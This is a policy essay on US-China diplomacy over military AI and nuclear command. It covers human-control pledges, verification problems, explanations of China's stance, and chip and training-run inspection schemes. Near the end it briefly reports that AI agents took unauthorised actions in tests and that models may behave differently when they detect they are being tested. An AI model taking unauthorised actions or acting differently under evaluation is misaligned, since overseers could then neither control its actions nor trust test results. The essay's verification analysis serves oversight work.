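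The ministry did not explain the refusal. The fullest explanation is from Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, as summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin wrote that China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and thought the declaration favoured countries that already led in the technology. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and wanted room to develop its own systems. The complaint about vagueness is less convincing because Li asked all countries at the same summit to uphold "prudence and responsibility".

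Jin also thought that the difficulty of verifying and enforcing any rule about secret military systems put off both China and the United States, since each feared the other would cheat. American officials have long made this objection to China's no-first-use pledge. If it influenced China, the two governments swapped positions in A Coruña. However, Jin is a journalist, and no Chinese official is known to have given this reason.

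### Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions

Two months after China declined to sign the blueprint in Seoul, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China therefore cannot have objected to the principle in every form. It may have preferred to deal directly with the United States, or it may have objected to the broader Seoul wording, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, not only over the decision itself.

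The difference between the Seoul wording and the Biden and Xi statement matters most for early warning. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm. If software had assessed the warning instead and reported to Soviet leaders that an attack was certain, they would still have decided whether to launch, but with only a few minutes and no reason to doubt the report. The Seoul wording would require a person to stay involved at Petrov's stage, but the Biden and Xi statement does not. Britain, France and the United States had jointly made the broader Seoul promise in 2022. China appears to be preparing a launch-on-warning posture, which gives it a practical reason to want software that assesses attacks quickly.

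American and Chinese writers have described the 2024 statement differently. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say it was not a formal agreement. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would have done so whatever the other did, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao (2026) calls the statement an "important consensus" that drew a clear red line. Both descriptions can be right, since two governments can announce a red line without taking on obligations to each other.

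Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and thinks that combining AI with nuclear systems may have benefits. He suggests instead that the two sides break nuclear operations into separate steps and identify the risk at each one. That could settle whether early warning should remain under human control. But he advises them not to rush into substantive military talks, because both governments guard information about their nuclear forces too closely.

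### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, including its military uses, but the talks went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Americans sent mostly technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try official talks again.

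The two governments first held the new dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

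Their two statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly matched. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that the next exchange would be "by November 2026". The Chinese version called them an AI dialogue and said "in November". The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China kept writing "AI".

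Neither statement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) that the channel could not rest on a verbal promise. It said the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. This standard is more demanding than the one China has set in its no-first-use treaty, although a media account cannot commit the government to it.

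It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that as the promised exchange. But five days later, a note on an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still said the next round was set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by the end of the month.

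### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The claim that the two leaders agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who made it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the agreement from him: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

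These versions would restrict armies very differently. If a commander orders 200 drones to attack a landing force and the drones choose which ships to hit, the attack satisfies the third version because a human launched the operation. It probably breaks the first, because no human is involved in choosing individual targets. Even the first version requires only human involvement, which is weaker than the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

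China's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it did not leave out military AI simply because it omits agreements.

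Trump's description was looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi both wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation to control the technology.

Most likely the two leaders said something similar about human control, and Bessent presented it as an agreement about armed forces. Xi would have had little reason to object, since China already says that weapons should remain under human control. But without a joint text, neither government could show that the other had broken the understanding. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing.

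### Why outsiders cannot see who decides

A drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which a crew could change in seconds. The 1998 non-targeting pledge had the same weakness. An inspector who read the drone's software would learn only how it worked that day, and the owner would reveal a great deal about how to defeat the drone.

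Even a perfect record of human approvals might not show that anyone had made a real decision. If software proposes 1,200 targets in a day and five officers are always on duty to approve them, each officer has six minutes per target. If it proposes 12,000, each has 36 seconds. A human approves every strike in both cases, but in the second the officers can do little more than trust the software.

Nuclear command is harder to observe, because governments keep it extremely secret and may never have to decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership was out of contact, a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation by firing rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and accounts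 still differ on how much discretion the crew had.

### Evidence that could help

Physical clues can sometimes show what a weapon can do. An operator cannot approve targets after launch if the drone has no radio link. If drones keep finding new targets while an enemy is jamming their radios, nobody is approving those targets. But a drone that attacks after losing contact may only be steering itself to a target an operator had already chosen. The pace of attacks is another clue. If an army's strikes rise tenfold while its command staff stays the same size, its officers are probably checking each strike less carefully.

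Records could help verify human control of conventional weapons. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon store a tamper-proof record of every attack, including who approved it and what they could see. The state would keep each record secret but deposit a short code calculated from it. The code would expose any later change to the record, like the scrambled list of empty silos that Patton and Podvig imagine. Inspectors could then ask for the records of a few attacks out of thousands.

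This would catch a state that rewrote its records after an attack, but not one that recorded false approvals at the time or left some weapons out of the scheme. An enemy would be unlikely to admit inspectors during a war, so most checking would happen afterwards. The method is close to useless for nuclear weapons, because the missiles would have landed before anyone could examine the launch record.

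Published rules also provide some evidence, more for the United States than for China. An American defence department directive sets out who must review autonomous weapons before the armed forces can use them. Congress wrote a policy on human control of nuclear weapons into law in December 2024, and it can question officials about whether they follow it. China's legislature does not oversee the armed forces in this way, and outsiders know of no Chinese rules that are as detailed.

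The incident channel could eventually supply a different kind of evidence. If China reported a failure that American intelligence had already detected, its other reports would become easier to believe, and its silence about such a failure would also be informative. But this test works only if the two governments first agree on what they must report, and the United States might not want to reveal what it had detected.

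### Why the United States has offered only a declaration

The United States has not offered China inspections of military AI either. As with non-targeting in 1998, it accepted an unverified promise that meant little change for it, since American policy already required human control of nuclear decisions.

A stricter rule would require larger concessions. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike. A treaty based on the broadest of Bessent's three versions could prohibit weapons that the directive allows. Inspectors would also need access to command software, and anyone who understands how a nuclear force receives its orders may find a way to block them. Even New START did not let inspectors examine command systems, and China has the same reason to refuse such access.

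MacCarthy and Schonander think inspections are unnecessary at this stage. They want regular exchanges between experts that don't require either government to give anything up in return for the other's restraint. Other American specialists want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would seek agreements that put some limits on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggests defining red lines, including for "autonomous military escalation".

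The case for pledges without inspections is strongest for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader gains little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and Xi, who has purged the commanders of his missile force, seems especially unlikely to give software that power. A leader who fears dying before he can order retaliation has more to gain, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. China's leaders may have had a similar fear while their nuclear force was small and easy to destroy, but nothing public suggests that China built such a system.

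The argument is weaker on the battlefield, where a state can gain by removing the human. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but feared being the only one to observe them. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam each other's radio links. Drones that had to wait for approval would often fail to attack, while drones that chose their own targets could still do so. Under the narrowest of Bessent's three versions, both countries could use drones that choose their own targets as long as a human had launched the operation.

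## Competing explanations, and what each predicts for AI

China has refused inspected limits on its nuclear weapons and has proposed none for AI. Four explanations could account for its preference for pledges. More than one may be true, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

### The caution of a weaker party

A state that is behind has two reasons to avoid limits that are verified by inspection. Inspectors may reveal the location of the state's weapons to a stronger rival, and a ceiling may make its inferiority permanent. Chinese officials give the first reason when they argue that a small nuclear force has to hide. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter, gave the second to explain why China declined the A Coruña declaration on military AI. The main evidence against this explanation is that China still does not publish the total size of its arsenal, even though the arsenal has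 roughly tripled since 2020.

If the explanation is right, China should become more open to AI inspections as it catches up, or sooner if the United States accepts equal limits. The kind of limit would matter. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. A freeze would preserve the American five-to-one lead, whereas an equal ceiling of 100 would stop the United States from adding more and let China grow fivefold. A government that feared being frozen in place should refuse the freeze and welcome the ceiling. If it feared exposure more, it might accept the ceiling but resist the inspectors.

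Chinese companies already publish many of their models' weights, but this is weak evidence that their government would admit inspectors. Companies that are behind have commercial reasons to give models away, and a Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the way China releases open models damages the economics of leading American companies.

### A lasting preference for principle and sovereignty

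China's arms-control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 contain much the same principles, as Mokry found in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (2026). In all three, China repeats its no-first-use pledge, opposes arms races and prefers to work through the United Nations. Mokry concludes that China puts "flexibility and norm-shaping over binding commitments and verification", and finds that its plans for AI also include few means of monitoring compliance. China grew far stronger over those thirty years, so weakness alone may not explain its policy. But officials may also have kept repeating these principles because doing so never caused them trouble.

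On this view, China would keep asking for agreed principles even after it caught up, and would want each government to supervise its own companies. It would object to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres even if the United States opened its own. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. This position fits the explanation only if the oversight leaves inspections to national governments.

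China's record on chemical and biological weapons is evidence against the idea that it objects to all inspections. China was a founding member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections, many of them at ordinary chemical plants. It has also long supported a binding verification mechanism for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The United States ended negotiations on one in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories without catching violators. China had less to lose in both cases than it would over nuclear weapons. It says it has no chemical or biological weapons, and since 2001 it has been able to support biological inspections knowing that American opposition made them unlikely. Even so, it has let foreign inspectors into its factories for almost thirty years under a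 treaty that bans the same weapons for everyone.

### Pledges meant to deflect limits

William Alberque makes this argument about nuclear weapons, and Dodge and Hochberg make it about AI. The best evidence in the nuclear case is an April 2026 speech in which Sun Xiaobo urged other states to sign a no-first-use treaty and dismissed an American proposal for arms talks.

Dodge and Hochberg also point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, and that other governments knew but lacked the will to enforce it. They add that the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping its arms-control treaties. Both states broke limits they had accepted, which is different from offering a pledge in order to avoid a limit. The German case is still a useful warning that inspectors achieve little if nobody acts on what they find.

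A government that wanted to deflect limits would offer a new pledge whenever someone else proposed a limit, and would lose interest in any rule once others could measure compliance. It would refuse even a check that revealed no secrets. In AI, China has had little to deflect, because the United States has not proposed a limit with inspections. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan to win the AI race. China may have been trying to prevent future limits, but the American government has since worked harder to do so.

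### The ordinary conduct of a great power

Great powers have usually preferred making promises to accepting limits until they could check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count silos and submarines. They did not admit each other's inspectors to missile bases until 1988. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China will make pledges while methods of checking are immature, and will accept limits more readily as the methods improve.

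American policy is the baseline for judging this explanation. Even under President Biden, who favoured more regulation than his successor, the United States preferred voluntary measures. Camp and Bachman describe two in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. One was a federal framework that companies could use to manage AI risks, and the other was a declaration on military AI that 55 countries endorsed. Biden also ordered American companies to report any training run using more than 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

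The Trump administration has since openly opposed international oversight of AI. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, said that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 1 September, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) that Washington would press other G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies. Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi Jinping's.

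Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that companies worried about their own models could stop voluntarily. But he wanted talks with China about avoiding shared risks, according to the Chinese news report *白宫反问AI公司* (凤凰网, 2026).

Against this baseline, China's failure to offer an inspected AI limit needs no explanation specific to China. But these American officials objected to restriction itself and did not say that inspectors would be unable to check it. If that is their real objection, better inspection methods alone will not change their minds. A lack of workable methods also poorly explains why China has refused nuclear limits, because Washington and Moscow have used such methods for decades. The caution of a weaker party explains both cases better, since China is behind in both nuclear weapons and AI.

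The table shows how China would probably respond to three possible developments under each explanation.

| Explanation | China catches up in AI | The United States offers equal limits | Checks become reliable and reveal few secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution of a weaker party | Becomes more open | Accepts, if inspectors do not expose too much | Becomes more open |
| Principle and sovereignty | Changes little | Accepts the principle but resists foreign inspectors | Prefers to check its own companies |
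| Deflection | Changes little | Offers a pledge instead | Finds another objection |
| Ordinary great-power conduct | Changes little | Waits until it can check the United States | Accepts if the United States does |

### What Chinese scientists have signed

Some prominent Chinese scientists want AI commitments that outsiders can verify. They have joined Western colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of five meetings since 2023. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for methods that would let states check one another's safety claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". Their statement, reprinted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for verifiable red lines for AI systems and an international body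 to coordinate standards and verification.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the Venice and Shanghai statements. Three well-known Chinese figures signed both: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI developer Zhipu, signed the Venice statement. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, and Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement.

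Tang, whose company is now called Z.ai, is also listed as an individual signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In September 2025, the appeal asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

Several of these scientists are close to the state. According to MIRI, Yao and Xue are among the leaders of China's AI safety association. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* quotes an official of the state planning agency as saying in July 2025 that several institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association's origins to years of work by the scientists and policy figures who promoted it.

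The organisers of the dialogues say that senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" about an earlier statement on red lines, signed in Beijing in March 2024, but the officials may only have been polite to distinguished guests. Huanqiu, a Chinese state media website, covered the Shanghai statement favourably but left out its call for verification. Yao also signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse at the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), does not mention verification.

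Chinese officials evidently let scientists, including some at state institutions, sign statements arguing for international verification. That is some evidence that the government doesn't deeply object to verification on grounds of sovereignty, but it doesn't show that the government agrees with the scientists. American scientists signed the same statements without changing American policy.

In August 2026 the Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting argued in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that governments should not wait for trust before they cooperate, because Cold War arms control had worked by checking compliance. Dong conceded that an AI safety pledge without external verification "offers scant reassurance" to Washington, but complained that American institutions write most of the standards for judging advanced models. Dong wanted rival states to design the checks together.

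### Counting chips

A cap on computing power would resemble a cap on missiles more closely than would any other limit governments might place on AI. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there. Each government would declare how many chips were in its country and where, and inspectors would then look for a random sample of them by serial number. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, a check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

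Sampling a list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Inspectors would have to compare the declarations with factory records to find those, and a small error could hide a lot of computing power. Suppose factories had made a million chips and inspectors could not account for 2% of them. If each of the 20,000 missing chips averaged 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, which is realistic for a chip from 2023, together they could reach Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations in less than five months.

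Governments could start recording new chips with existing methods, but they lack complete records of the chips companies have already sold. Dodge and Hochberg recount, for example, that Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted American chips were going.

An honest Chinese declaration might reveal how many chips had reached China in breach of American export rules, and so help the United States close the gaps. That would give China a reason not to make one, even if it meant to respect the ceiling. The United States could remove that reason by promising not to act on what the first declaration revealed.

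### Inspecting data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 100,000 chips of the 2023 generation needs about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its electrical and cooling equipment. Inspectors could visit the site, count the chips and see how the servers were connected. These visits would resemble inspections of missile bases and could begin sooner than any check on software. But the 20,000 missing chips would need less than 30 megawatts, so their owner could pass them off as an ordinary data centre or spread them over several buildings.

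China's case for nuclear secrecy does not apply well to large civilian data centres, because foreign governments can already find them. It applies better to military computing sites, which the United States would also want to protect. Even a thorough inspection would not show what the chips were calculating.

### Checking training runs

To find out what the chips had been used for, inspectors would need records from the chips. In 2023 the American researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a short code calculated from the weights of the model it was training. The developer would keep a detailed record of the whole training run. Inspectors would collect codes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a point in that record. They would then repeat a small part of the training to check that it gave the recorded result. A code that matched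 no declared run would suggest that the developer had hidden a training run.

This method is further from use than counting chips or visiting data centres. It requires tamper-proof chips, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They found that engineers had yet to build or rigorously test many of the technologies. Dong's assessment in 2026 was similar. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that a computer ran a particular calculation without revealing a model's weights, but the tools and rules for checking AI are far from settled.

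Monitoring features inside chips would also raise China's fear of foreign control. In July 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China, after American legislators had called for chips that report their location. Officials with that worry would be unlikely to accept American monitoring features in every Chinese data centre. They might prefer separate devices that engineers from both countries built and inspected together.

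The red lines that scientists called for in Shanghai would be even harder to check, because they concern how a model behaves. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour. Dong mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models. But a test that finds no dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

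### Where AI differs from warheads

Governments own their nuclear missiles, but private companies develop most of the leading AI models. An AI treaty would therefore need national laws that let inspectors into company premises. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this is possible, but AI companies have more to fear from a leak. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, whereas one who stole a chemical plant's plans would still have to build the plant.

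The same chips and models also serve civilian and military purposes. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email without any change that an inspector could see. They conclude that neither computing power nor weights are suitable for inspections or ceilings. They are right about how people use a model, but less convincing about chips, because the strict export controls they recommend also depend on knowing where chips go. Better tracking would help to enforce a treaty too. A ceiling on computing power would still do more harm to civilian work than one on missiles, because it would restrict hospitals and banks as well as armies.

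Any numerical limit on AI would also go out of date quickly. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10^26 calculations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to keep the same abilities out of reach.

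Negotiators rarely work as fast as AI changes. According to Geopolitechs, Jin thinks this mismatch helped to put both China and the United States off the A Coruña declaration. The scientists in Venice suggested thresholds based on what a model can do, which would not go out of date in this way. Inspectors would then depend on testing the model, which is less reliable than counting chips.

### A small offer that would test the explanations

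The two governments could start with a much smaller step than a ceiling. Each could declare how many advanced chips its five largest civilian data centres contain, and let the other's inspectors count them at one site chosen at random. The inspectors would not examine software, and neither country would have to slow its AI development.

If China agreed, that would be evidence against both deflection and a strict attachment to sovereignty. If it agreed only after an American promise to overlook smuggled chips, the caution of a weaker party would be a more likely explanation. A flat refusal would be harder to interpret, because deflection and sovereignty both predict one. If China made the offer first, the American response would be just as informative. Either leader could propose it at the G20 summit in Miami.
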